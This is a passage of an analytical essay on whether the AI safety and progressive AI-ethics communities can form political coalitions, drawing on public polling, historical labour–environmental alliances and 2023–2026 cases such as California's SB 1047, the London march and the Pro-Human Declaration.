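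Bracy gives no example of this criticism. Effective altruists make the opposite complaint, that most of the public attacks come from AI ethics researchers. Both sides can be sincere, because people remember the criticism aimed at them.

Bracy's explanation includes language as well as money. Bracy argues that progressives who call AI "fancy autocomplete" have nothing to say to people who can see it changing their lives. Progressives who do take it seriously talk about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism", while conservatives talk about children, marriage and what it means to be human. Insiders have made a similar criticism of AI safety's own abstract arguments. Bracy, who leads a coalition of 40 groups, was invited by the Future of Life Institute to a conference in New Orleans with religious leaders, bereaved parents and right-wing influencers, and had never met 97% of the people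 in the room. This suggests that a coalition leader can be as cut off from people with other politics as a regular on LessWrong.

The safety community has meanwhile come to rely less on quiet persuasion. Yudkowsky and Soares met Bernie Sanders at their institute's Berkeley office in February 2026, and Soares spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest a month later. So the two communities' methods now differ less than their reputations suggest.

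### Which risks move people

Building popular power depends on what the public will act on. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to take AI more seriously, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the foundation's announcement of the results, reports that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with the current rules by three to one.

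The announcement shortens its questions to phrases such as "AI replacing human relationships" and does not give the answer scale, so the 60% could include people who were only slightly concerned.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper co-written by Seismic staff, puts concern about losing control of AI at a steady 60% or so across various polls. It acknowledges that other studies suggest some decline in concern about AI's harms, but it reports nothing close to a collapse. Safety campaigners nonetheless attribute to Seismic a finding that would be bad news for them, that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The foundation's survey took place only once, so it could not have measured a fall by itself, and the announcement does not mention one.

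The figure may come from comparing polls that set different thresholds for counting someone as concerned. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) shows how easily this could happen. It asked 1,509 American adults how concerned they were about "AI dominating humans". About 28% were somewhat concerned, 20% very concerned and 21% extremely concerned. Counting all three groups gives 69%, but leaving out the first gives 41%. Comparing the higher number from one year with the lower number from another would show a large fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

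Being concerned about a danger is also different from acting on it, so Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk also ranked last or second to last in most groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

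The method only ranks messages, so it cannot show that warnings about extinction have no effect. A respondent moved by all 18 messages would still have had to call some of them the least compelling. Respondents also did not sign anything, and the test did not include messages that link job losses to loss of control, which a coalition would probably use. Jobs may also be a weaker theme than the ranking suggests. In focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely thought of politics as the remedy and often felt that it was up to them to retrain.

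Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about extinction did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to take in dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The message test did not examine any of these explanations. Trippenbach and colleagues add that AI safety people are unusual because warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. If so, people in the community are likely to misjudge what will persuade others by relying on their own experience.

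Both communities' preferred messages can fail to persuade the public. *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a post about the Seismic results, notes that people expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention. An advocate who warns about AI-designed diseases would be asking them to reverse that belief. On the progressive side, the claim that AI is a scam would probably not persuade one of the groups that Trippenbach and colleagues consider most ready to act. Its members are educated city-dwellers who protest more often than most people. They use AI a great deal and would trust it with their finances, but worry about its dangers.

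AI ranked well below war, climate change and unemployment when Seismic asked people about important problems in 2025, but people seem to care more about it now. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by November, 56% of voters in one poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more people cited corruption or the cost of living. Persuading officials quietly becomes harder as voters pay more attention, because officials then have to weigh expert advice against the demands of angry constituents.

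### The fear of polarization

Some safety advocates accept that progressives could bring them numbers but think the price would be too high. Their argument has three premises:

1. Working with the left makes AI safety look like a left-wing cause.
2. The right then turns against it.
3. AI laws need support from both parties.

The 2026 essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* defends a version of this. It gives the example of an astronomer who discovers that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth, and who posts about zoning reform between appearances before Congress. People would start to wonder whether she believed in the asteroid. The essay therefore argues that safety advocates should take part in politics only where AI requires it and keep quiet about housing, immigration or the Middle East, and that their organisations should stay non-partisan and find champions in both parties.

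This advice allows an alliance with a union over AI, but it would rule out a joint statement that also called for rent control. People who believe there are no single-issue struggles may see the call for rent control as part of the purpose, so the advice is harder for progressives to follow than for most safety researchers.

The essay's main evidence is climate change, which polarized Americans even though campaigners presented it as a threat to everybody's children. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* treats the climate movement as a model, because it brought very different groups together by linking immediate harms such as traffic pollution to long-term danger. Both can be true, since a movement can grow large while losing one political party's support.

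The essay gives three reasons for the climate movement's trouble. Fossil-fuel companies spent decades and billions of dollars portraying it as left-wing, its solutions resembled things the left already wanted, and its activists took up too many other causes. More discipline among activists would remove only the third. The first two already apply to AI. Johnston (2026) reported in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders were promoting claims that people who warn about AI serve left-wing or globalist agendas, and that these claims had gained support among several politicians and in the White House. Humans First was attacked even though it had courted the right. Working with the left may make the left-wing label more convincing, but opponents will apply it either way.

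The Trump administration's hostility to effective altruists only partly supports the second premise. David Sacks, who was leading much of the administration's technology policy, denounced them repeatedly, even though they were less left-wing and more fond of technology than his other critics. Leicht blames some of the hostility on hasty political alliances that the safety movement had made in the past. He also attributes it to the absence of effective altruists in the Republican Party. If Sacks had spoken the same way about people who worry about jobs or children's mental health, he would have offended powerful Republican lawmakers. On this account, AI safety was hurt by its lack of allies on the right as well as by its alliances on the left.

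The journalist Garrison Lovely rejects the second premise for any issue that is popular enough. He argues in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, posted on LessWrong under the name garrison (2026), that a politician who takes up a popular cause looks better and the cause looks no worse. Trump retreated on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis under fierce partisan criticism. Republican attacks on Joe Biden's handling of the border did not make him want looser border controls. When Sanders opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, right-wing users wrote that they disliked him but agreed.

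Lovely chose these cases to fit the argument, and the tariff case is doubtful evidence about AI. Investors welcomed the retreat on tariffs but would probably hate a pause in AI development, and Lovely concedes that it will be exceedingly difficult to get Trump to do something he thinks will hurt the stock market. Climate change is also a counterexample, unless climate action was never popular enough to count.

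Recent polling gives Lovely's argument some support. Gallup (2026) found that 35% of Republicans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 41% a year earlier, the largest fall of any political group. Sanders and several Democrats had spent much of that year attacking AI companies, and Republicans did not respond by defending the companies. Republicans were still the most trusting group, though, and distrust of business does not necessarily mean support for a particular law.

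The third premise holds in Washington but not everywhere. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Suppose 42 Democrats and 18 Republicans support a law on testing AI models, and an alliance with unions would win over five more Democrats. The alliance would help if it drove away fewer than five Republicans, but the bill would fail if it drove away more than five. In California, where Democrats can pass a law alone, losing every Republican would make no difference. But Congress can override state laws, and it took senators from both parties to defeat the moratorium in 2025.

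Winning over the right can also alienate progressives. Leicht wanted safety advocates to make a deal with the tech right in 2025, accepting a federal law that would override state AI laws in exchange for rules for the most advanced models. Such a deal might have calmed the administration. It could also have wiped out state protections for tenants and job applicants that progressive groups had spent years winning, leaving those groups little reason to trust AI safety people again.

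## What kinds of coalition can span such differences

Progressive groups would have suffered most from Leicht's proposed deal if they had been relying on safety advocates to defend state AI laws. Groups that merely oppose the same company cannot betray each other like this, but they cannot plan much together either. The more closely two groups cooperate, the more they have to agree on, and the more of the barriers between them they have to overcome:

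| Form of coalition | What the groups do | What they must overcome | What they can ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel action | Oppose the same companies separately, without contact | Very little | Differences in language, beliefs, membership and funding |
| Single-issue alliance | Campaign together for one measure, each for its own reasons | Words with two meanings, and reluctance to appear together | Which harm matters most, and why |
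| Negotiated package | Support each other's measures in return | Unequal priorities, and doubt that the other side will keep its word | Private beliefs, manners and social life |
| Merged movement | Share leaders, money and aims | Every barrier | Nothing |

### Acting in parallel

In 2023 Remmelt Ellen, who works in AI safety, urged the movement's funders to pay for lawsuits by writers and artists whose work AI companies had copied to train their models. Creatives had already filed six class actions in the United States but none in the European Union, where Ellen thought they had a better case. AI ethics researchers were helping the creatives but had little money. Ellen did not expect the AI safety and AI ethics communities ever to like each other, but thought that an unconditional grant would ease the conflict between them and that the lawsuits would slow the companies down.

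One supporter compared the artists to local people who oppose a coal power station because it would spoil their view. A climate group may not care about the view, but it would be foolish not to help the local people, because delays might kill the project. The comparison also contains the best objection to the plan, since the local people would be content if the company built the station elsewhere. Another reader pointed out that AI companies could similarly pay artists royalties and carry on. Ellen replied that artists want the right to refuse as well as money. But if a plaintiff settles, the case ends, and a funder who promised to attach no conditions cannot object.

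Other readers doubted that lawsuits suited the danger, since courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened, and an AI system might become dangerous suddenly, perhaps before its release. One reader wanted results within a year and preferred to campaign for a worldwide pause. Ellen replied that governments took from 1946 to 1968 to agree on a nuclear non-proliferation treaty. She accepted another reader's point that a lost case could set a bad precedent. Another reader feared that "nuisance lawsuits" would turn sympathetic staff at the AI companies against the movement. The same objection would apply to most kinds of outside pressure, so it is a weaker reason to reject this plan than the prospect of a settlement.

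A grant also brings the two sides into some contact, and money can change what the recipient asks for. In *Social movement coalitions*, a research review, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) describe how the Ogoni people of Nigeria won the support of Greenpeace and other international organisations by playing down their main demand, for indigenous rights and autonomy, and talking about pollution instead.

Groups that protest side by side can seem more closely allied than they are. In November 1999, environmentalists dressed as sea turtles and members of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, protested against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, and reporters announced a new alliance. *Blue-Green Coalitions* (Gould, Lewis and Roberts, 2004) found that the unions and the mainstream environmental groups had hardly worked together beforehand. The unions talked about wages and imports, and the environmentalists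 talked about logging and endangered species. Eighteen months later, they took opposite sides on drilling for oil in an Alaskan wildlife refuge.

### One measure, different reasons

Groups in a single-issue alliance have to meet and agree on a measure, but they can keep their own reasons for wanting it. The Public Welfare Foundation's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) describes such alliances as most useful for mobilising people quickly and less useful for long-term coordination.

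In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) similarly proposed using incompletely theorized agreements in AI policy. In these agreements, an idea from constitutional law, people support the same decision without resolving their deeper disagreement. They suit urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to be settled soon. Stix and Maas credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

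Both communities might support limits on AI tools that governments or companies could use to manipulate people. A civil liberties group would want to stop existing surveillance and commercial manipulation. A longtermist might worry more that a future government would use the tools to make its values permanent. Neither would have to accept the other's reason, and a bill setting these limits would not need to mention extinction.

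In the late nineteenth century, American farmers, temperance activists and a consumers' league all campaigned against impure food, but for different reasons. The farmers feared big business in the East, the temperance activists believed that bad food gave people a taste for alcohol, and the consumers' league thought women had to protect their households. Haydu, who studied the campaign, concluded that this variety of reasons helped the coalition grow. Van Dyke and Amos infer from this and other cases that loose alliances need less shared ideology than coalitions whose members meet often and plan events together.

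Partners who have never discussed their reasons for an agreement do not know when it will end. Suppose a safety group supports a halt to new data centres to slow AI development, and a residents' group supports it to protect the water supply. If a company designs a data centre that uses hardly any water, the residents may drop out. If researchers learn to train powerful models on existing machines, the safety group may lose interest. In either case, the remaining partner may feel deserted even though the other has broken no promise.

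Political changes have ended coalitions before. Feminists for Life, which opposes abortion, worked with other feminist organisations on equal rights and domestic violence in the early 1970s. Van Dyke and Amos report that it had trouble finding partners after *Roe v. Wade* made abortion a central feminist issue. An American antiwar coalition dissolved after Democrats won the White House, because many of its members had seen Republican leadership as the problem. A coalition against the Trump administration's AI policy could end the same way.

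Partners could limit the damage by telling each other at the start what would make them leave. But that takes time, and incompletely theorized agreements are attractive partly because they are quick to reach. Stix and Maas also acknowledge that a quick agreement on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. They are most worried about agreements on vague principles. A statement that developers should build AI responsibly doesn't commit anyone to anything, unlike a certification scheme with named tests.

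### Trading provisions in a bill

Many measures matter a great deal to one community and very little to the other, so the two have to trade. Suppose a safety group and a progressive group each give points to three provisions of a state bill (all the numbers here are invented):

| Provision | Value to the safety group | Value to the progressive group |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for catastrophic risk | 10 | 1 |
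| Bias audits | 1 | 5 |
| Worker protections | 1 | 6 |
| All three | 12 | 12 |

If the groups work separately, a bill with only the tests has a 20% chance of passing, and a bill with the audits and worker protections has a 25% chance. On average, the safety group gets 0.2 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5 points, and the progressive group gets 0.25 × 11 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.95. If they lobby together for one bill with everything in it, the bill has a 40% chance of passing, and each group gets an average of 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 points. Both groups are better off with the combined bill if its chance of passing is above about 25%.

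Then a committee chair offers to support the bill if it loses the worker protections, which employers dislike. This would raise the bill's chance of passing to 55%. The safety group would get 0.55 × 11 = 6.05 points, but the progressive group would get only 0.55 × 6 = 3.3. Dropping the protections benefits the safety group if the chance rises above 44%, but benefits the progressive group only if it rises above 80%, so the groups disagree about the offer at any chance in between. If the chair objected to the tests instead, the progressive group would gain from dropping them at any chance above 44%, but the safety group would lose even if the rest of the bill were certain to pass.

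The progressive group can protect itself if the bill needs its supporters. If it would walk out over the worker protections and the bill's chance of passing would then fall to 35%, the safety group would get 0.35 × 11 = 3.85 points, so it would do better to keep its word. The prospect of future bills also gives the safety group a reason to keep its word. Accepting the chair's offer gains it 1.25 points this year, but if the progressive group then refuses to cooperate on a similar bill next year, the safety group loses 2.3 points, falling from 4.8 to 2.5. The safety group therefore does better to keep its word if it thinks there is at least a 54% chance that it will need the same partner again.

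Two beliefs common in AI safety make this kind of deal harder to sustain. Someone who expects superintelligence very soon has little reason to care about next year's bill. Someone who puts preventing extinction far above everything else might give the tests 1,000 points instead of 10. The safety group would then give up the worker protections to raise the bill's chance of passing by just 0.04 percentage points. A progressive group could therefore reasonably want more than a verbal promise, even from a partner it considers honest.

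The safety group could do better by campaigning for the worker protections before anyone votes on the tests. Gould and colleagues found that American environmentalists seldom gave unions this kind of support. The environmentalists expected unions to support wilderness protection and clean energy but said little about plant closings and stagnant wages, although unions had often helped with environmental causes.

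### The letter of 1990

Some progressives want more than a trade. The SouthWest Organizing Project (1990), a community group in Albuquerque, wrote to ten large American environmental organisations with complaints that people in AI safety would recognise. It said the organisations had few people of colour in senior posts. They took money from companies including Exxon, Dow Chemical and Waste Management, and so could not represent the people polluters were harming. They also campaigned to protect land without regard for those who lived off it, and some had opposed sheep grazing by a Chicano-run project in one of the poorest parts of the country. The letter's 100 or so signatories gave the organisations 60 days to stop working in communities of colour, and told them not to resume until people from those communities made up 35 to 40% of their staff. That April, the Los Angeles Times' *Race, Poverty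 Issues Grow Among Environmentalists* reported that a New Orleans group had joined a letter condemning the movement's "whiteness".

Michael Fischer, then director of the Sierra Club, told High Country News twenty years later that his first reaction to the letter was "irritation and resentment". But he had already been trying to persuade a reluctant board to help polluted neighbourhoods, and he realised it would strengthen his case. In 1991 he attended a summit of environmentalists of colour, where he and another director listened to three hours of criticism and had three minutes to reply. The Sierra Club hired its first environmental justice organiser the next year.

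By 2010 the club had 12 of them, and the programme cost about $1 million a year, roughly 1% of the club's 2008 revenue as given in High Country News. The club's members and leaders were still mostly white. Several of the other organisations also started programmes or hired staff. The president of the Environmental Defense Fund thought the letter had ignored the good relationships his group already had.

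Michael Leon Guerrero, who was on the Albuquerque group's staff in 1990, thinks many environmentalists misunderstood the request. In *Letter of intent*, he says the signatories wanted environmentalists to join a wider struggle for economic and social justice, and were not asking for a place in the environmental movement. The environmental organisations had mostly offered jobs and partnerships to people who wanted the organisations to change their purpose. AI safety groups could make the same mistake if they hired a more diverse staff and expected this to satisfy people who want them to fight corporate power.

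Changing a group's purpose would amount to merging movements, which specialists have reasons to refuse. One Sierra Club board member complained that Fischer was turning a conservation group into "a social welfare organization". People who joined AI safety to prevent extinction would probably have the same objection to spending its money on housing. Stix and Maas also oppose a full merger, because some projects matter to only one community and a field benefits from different approaches.

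A movement that promises to follow a community's lead may find the community divided. In 2009 the Hopi Tribal Council symbolically banned the Sierra Club and three other groups from its land for helping to close a power station that bought Hopi coal. But many leaders of the campaign against coal were Hopi or Navajo. An AI safety group that promised to follow the unions on data centres would similarly have to choose between unions.

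### What bridge builders do

Fischer was a bridge builder of a sort, because he could explain the critics to his board and had some power to act on their criticism. In *Labor and the Environmental Movement*, the sociologist Brian Obach describes two people who took much longer to trust each other. In the 1980s Sandy Fonda led an environmental group in Fulton County, New York, that wanted the local tanneries to stop polluting a river. Bill Towne, a union official, sided with the tannery owners, who said the cost would put them out of business. At one press conference Towne slammed a door in Fonda's face.

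People in a statewide network of unions and environmentalists kept telling Towne and Fonda that they should meet. In 1989 the two agreed to take questions together at a workshop. A year later they both happened to join the board of a community college, where they took the same side in a funding dispute. By the mid-1990s, when the state proposed a stricter standard for the river, they were friends. The owners again predicted ruin. This time Towne read out at a public hearing what the owners had said in private ten years earlier, when they had planned to accept the stricter standard later. Tannery workers began reporting pollution to Towne, who passed the information to Fonda, and Fonda's group gave the union technical advice.

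The network's members had vouched for each side to the other, so Towne and Fonda could carry information and bring their organisations with them. Without such people, groups may not notice that they have anything in common. Van Dyke and Amos give the example of a strike by day-care workers in Berlin. Feminist organisations never joined it, partly because nobody inside them made the case for the strikers.

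Fred Rose, a former organiser at a Tacoma shipyard, thought that bridge builders had to understand both working-class and middle-class culture. His book, *Coalitions Across the Class Divide*, was based on more than 200 interviews and 271 telephone surveys, mainly with people in labour, peace and environmental groups. According to Lyon-Callo's review, Rose found that working-class groups organised around their members' immediate interests, while middle-class groups tried to educate people and change their values. Loggers trusted experience, while environmentalists trusted studies. Union members thought the environmentalists' long search for consensus wasted time, and the environmentalists found unions too hierarchical. The most successful coalitions had a leader who was "bilingual" in these cultures.

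Lyon-Callo was sympathetic but complained that Fred Rose's book rarely gave data for its claims and never clearly defined the two classes. The book also discussed the logging conflict at length, although Rose had apparently not interviewed any timber workers. Obach goes further and argues that legal and economic constraints explain these conflicts better than culture does. American labour law steers unions towards wages and working conditions, and employers can turn workers against environmental rules by threatening their jobs.

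The Fulton County case supports both accounts. Towne opposed Fonda because he feared for his members' jobs, and better manners would not have removed that fear. But the workers handled the chemicals that Fonda wanted to restrict, so the two sides had shared an interest for years before their leaders could talk about it.

A common opponent can also bring groups together. When Kaiser Aluminum locked out 3,000 steelworkers in Washington state, their union allied with Earth First!, a radical environmental group. The financier Charles Hurwitz controlled both Kaiser and a company that was cutting Californian redwoods. The union sued over the logging, and the environmentalists backed efforts to help the workers. But The American Prospect's *Solidarity Sometimes* warns that such alliances may not outlast the dispute. The mine workers' union welcomed thousands of outside supporters during a 1989 strike,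 but later helped lead an industry-backed group that opposed the Kyoto climate treaty.

Van Dyke and Amos list five things that help coalitions form: personal ties, suitable organisational structures, compatible beliefs and identities, threats or opportunities from outside, and resources. The two AI communities face a common threat from attempts to override state laws, and one of them has plenty of money. Personal ties between them are scarcer, and few researchers publish in both fields. It would be cheap to create more ties, for instance by paying people to spend a year working for a group on the other side, though someone paid by an AI safety funder might not win much trust.

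Most of this evidence comes from coalitions that formed. Gould and colleagues point out that researchers rarely document failures, so nobody knows how often a trusted go-between made no difference. Van Dyke and Amos also found surprisingly few studies of whether coalitions help movements succeed.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Fred Rose studied a divide between manual workers and professionals. AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly belong to the same class, and may have studied in the same departments. His findings are therefore more useful to a safety group that wants to work with a union than to one that wants to work with ethics researchers.

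Obach found that virtually every conflict between unions and environmentalists involved a threat to jobs. AI safety groups threaten few union jobs, apart from those of builders who want to work on data centres, and slower AI development might protect many others. This should make an alliance with unions easier than it was for Fonda. But safety groups have closer ties to the AI industry than environmental organisations had to the oil industry in 1990. Those organisations took donations from oil companies, whereas members of the AI safety community helped found some AI companies.

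The timescale is also different. Towne said the tannery owners had made the same threats for more than fifteen years, until neither his members nor the regulators listened any more. Many people in AI safety do not expect to have fifteen years, and nobody can test a warning about extinction by waiting to see whether it comes true.

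## Coalitions tried on AI governance, 2023 to 2026

The open letters of 2023 drove the two communities apart, but the communities have worked together several times since, usually with other partners. The cases range from a bill that combined two groups' proposals to a march with a single slogan. Reporters mostly write about alliances that form, so it is much harder to find out who refused to join one.

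### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies building the largest AI models to take precautions against a catastrophe. Two of its co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety and the youth organisation Encode Justice, already campaigned on the dangers of AI. The third, Economic Security Project Action, is a progressive non-profit that wants more people to share in AI's benefits. Scott Alexander, whose account on Astral Codex Ten relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, says the non-profit proposed CalCompute, a state-owned computing cluster where academics could train socially useful models without asking venture capitalists for money. As Alexander understood it, somebody made a deal to put both sides' proposals into one bill. This was the easiest kind of package to negotiate, since neither side seems to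 have given anything up.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill for another reason. Judging by its letter to the governor, it mainly wanted to stop AI from copying its members' voices and taking their jobs. Encode Justice recruited more than 100 of the union's members. According to the policy writer Dean Ball, some of them dismissed the idea of a catastrophe but supported the bill anyway. Ball meant this as a criticism, but members of a coalition don't need to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. A later open letter from people in show business did mention existential risk.

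The main barrier was suspicion about money. Opponents called the bill a plot by big AI companies to control their own regulation, and accused Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety of having a conflict of interest because he owned shares in an AI company. Hendrycks gave up the shares, worth about $20 million. OpenAI, Google and Meta then opposed the bill, which made the plot hard to believe. However, Elon Musk's xAI, which Hendrycks advised, supported it, and so did Anthropic after the sponsors took its comments into account, so a suspicious progressive could still have asked why those two companies liked it.

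The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. In a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, Californians favoured it by 62% to 25%. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, saying that it covered only the largest models and that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Alexander thought this insincere and suspected the influence of Ron Conway, an investor who had helped Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021, though this is a guess. The coalition lost because Newsom could stop the bill and its members had no obvious way to make him regret doing so, not because they fell out with each other. The following year Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law by Wiener that kept the plan for a public computing cluster.

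The veto started an argument about whether to seek more allies on the left. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for effective altruists, asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" for a much larger bill that also addressed the concerns of unions, actors and AI ethics researchers. Ball urged them not to enter an "unholy alliance". He thought the safety community was pro-technology and would do better to split SB 1047 into smaller measures, such as audits or whistleblower protections.

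Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a year earlier he would have told Ball not to worry, because the left would never have accepted such an alliance. But the socialist magazine *Jacobin* had described the fight over the bill as "capitalism versus humanity", and another, *Current Affairs*, had supported the bill too. Alexander attributed this to safety people finally showing that they would oppose technology companies. If so, publicly backing a measure that rich friends dislike does win trust. But in the passage Alexander quotes, *Current Affairs* editor Nathan Robinson gave a different reason, which was that he had used AI tools and found them far more powerful than he had expected. Both explanations may be right, and two magazines are too few to decide between them.

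### The fight over state AI laws

In the summer of 2025 the tech right tried to use a large budget bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The opponents agreed on very little else. Gage lists Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders on the left, and on the right the broadcaster Steve Bannon, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, and Senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul. More than 290 state lawmakers had already objected. An amendment to remove the ban, sponsored by Democrats Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey and Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Susan Collins, passed by 99 votes to 1.

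Cultural barriers hardly mattered here, because the coalition's members had to agree only on what they opposed. A senator could vote for the amendment to protect tenants, children, musicians or the powers of the states, without having to meet anyone who had a different reason. This coalition was closest to parallel action, though the four sponsors must have cooperated on the text.

The size of the majority probably exaggerates how widely senators shared this view. Once the ban was sure to fail, a senator who had supported it gained nothing by voting for it. The victory was also incomplete, because the ban's supporters tried again through the annual defence bill, and President Trump's executive order against state laws in December set up a task force to sue the states. The coalition had agreed that the federal government should not override state laws but had not agreed on what it should do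 instead, so the coalition had no proposal of its own when the ban came back.

Such allies can split when they have to choose a remedy, as campaigners for children's safety online did. According to Gage, these campaigners agree that companies should be accountable. Fairplay, Encode (the youth group from SB 1047) and Design It For Us want companies to have a legal duty of care towards young users and to check users' ages. Digital rights groups reject age checks, and one of them, the Center for Democracy and Technology, signed a letter against them with Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group. The coalition's members wanted different laws, so treating each other more politely would not have kept them together.

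### The London march

A march through London in late February 2026 tested whether AI safety campaigners and the activist left could protest together. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a British group founded a few months earlier by Frieda Lurken, who had helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a meeting afterwards. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

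The marchers had very different worries. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI was copying their work, and one had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". Others talked about data centres and their water use, and Global Action Plan, which was coordinating protests against data centres that weekend, supported the march. A man with a master's degree in computational intelligence was worried about extinction. Few of the people *Transformer* spoke to had followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military AI, which had filled the news that week, so the organisers had evidently reached beyond the usual audience for AI policy.

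The organisers stopped outside several companies' offices and gave the microphone to people with different concerns, without trying to settle which harm mattered most. PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk, while Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and barely mentioned AI. At the meeting afterwards, people discussed their fears in small groups and were encouraged to disagree politely. Lurken told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" and that nobody had to play present harms off against future ones. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's international organisation, told the crowd that they had different concerns but had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down.

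This seems to have worked for a day, partly because a slogan leaves the policy details open. PauseAI wants to pause development of the most powerful AI systems. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would have legally binding power to decide how AI develops. An assembly could vote for a pause, but it could also ban AI art and let development of those systems continue. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction would then have to accept the decision or oppose the process they had marched for. That choice will arise only if a government offers an assembly, and assemblies have seldom had much influence, even on the issues where campaigners have been asking for them longest.

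### The Pro-Human Declaration

The Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter had angered Gebru and her colleagues in 2023, set out to build a much broader coalition. In January 2026 it brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans, where Catherine Bracy found herself among strangers. Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The guests included progressives who had once urged Bernie Sanders to run for president, conservative broadcasters, church leaders and union officials. The secrecy must have made it hard for anyone to decline because of who else was invited.

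The organisers also left out the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of the Institute told Nguyen that AI companies' size and money had tended to make their views dominate at other conferences. In 2017 the Institute published an earlier set of principles with the support of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. Leaving their companies out this time removed one of the main reasons a union might have distrusted the meeting.

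Those present approved 33 principles, each with at least 94% support. The Institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), groups them under five themes, including human control of AI, avoiding concentrations of power, and holding companies responsible. Under the more specific principles, AI systems should never have legal personhood, companies should label bots, and executives should face criminal charges for certain egregious harms. Tegmark's remark in 2023 that extinction would make every other issue irrelevant had sounded to some people like a ranking of issues. The declaration avoids this by listing loss of control alongside monopoly and damage to children.

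The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also turns one of the left's charges against AI safety, its links to transhumanism, into common ground. The preamble criticizes an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Michael Toscano, a fellow at the conservative Institute for Family Studies, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project". Gebru and Torres would agree with much of that, although they trace AI safety itself to transhumanism. People who accept their history may find the Future of Life Institute's opposition to transhumanism unconvincing, but the Institute has put its name to a text that rejects it.

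*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of 42 organisations on its website. Among them are the safety groups PauseAI and ControlAI. The progressive groups include the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Economic Security Project, whose political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047. No organisation on the list campaigns mainly on racial justice, and neither Gebru's institute nor the AI Now Institute appears. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and is president of the Signal Foundation, signed as an individual. The absent groups may have declined, or the organisers may never have asked them.

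The AFL-CIO's absence is better documented. The Institute first told *The Verge* that the federation had signed, then corrected this to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The federation's members disagree about data centres, which could explain its caution, but Nguyen does not report a reason.

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, missed the meeting but helped to draft the text. She told Nguyen that her union and the Institute had been on "parallel tracks" without knowing it. She joined because the teachers could put only so much pressure on lawmakers by themselves, but lawmakers would be nervous if other unions, churches and some of their opponents made the same demand. This tactical reasoning does not seem to have required her to share the Institute's views on superintelligence.

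### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026, the Institute presented this alliance publicly at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which several hundred people attended. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) described the event's purpose as persuading Congress to act faster. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, listed speakers from most parts of American politics, including the progressive congressman Greg Casar, Senator Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and a researcher who had left Anthropic over safety fears. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, also spoke, although her federation's name was not on the declaration.

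Sanders had been moving towards the safety community for months. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted early in September that he was siding with the "doomers" while others still dismissed their warnings as hype that helps the industry. He and Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He also arranged a Senate briefing, and Common Dreams listed its experts as Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and the safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. He kept his older complaints, calling AI companies' owners oligarchs and telling the Assembly that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs. He is the clearest example of a bridge builder between the two communities because he talks about extinction to people who trust him on wages.

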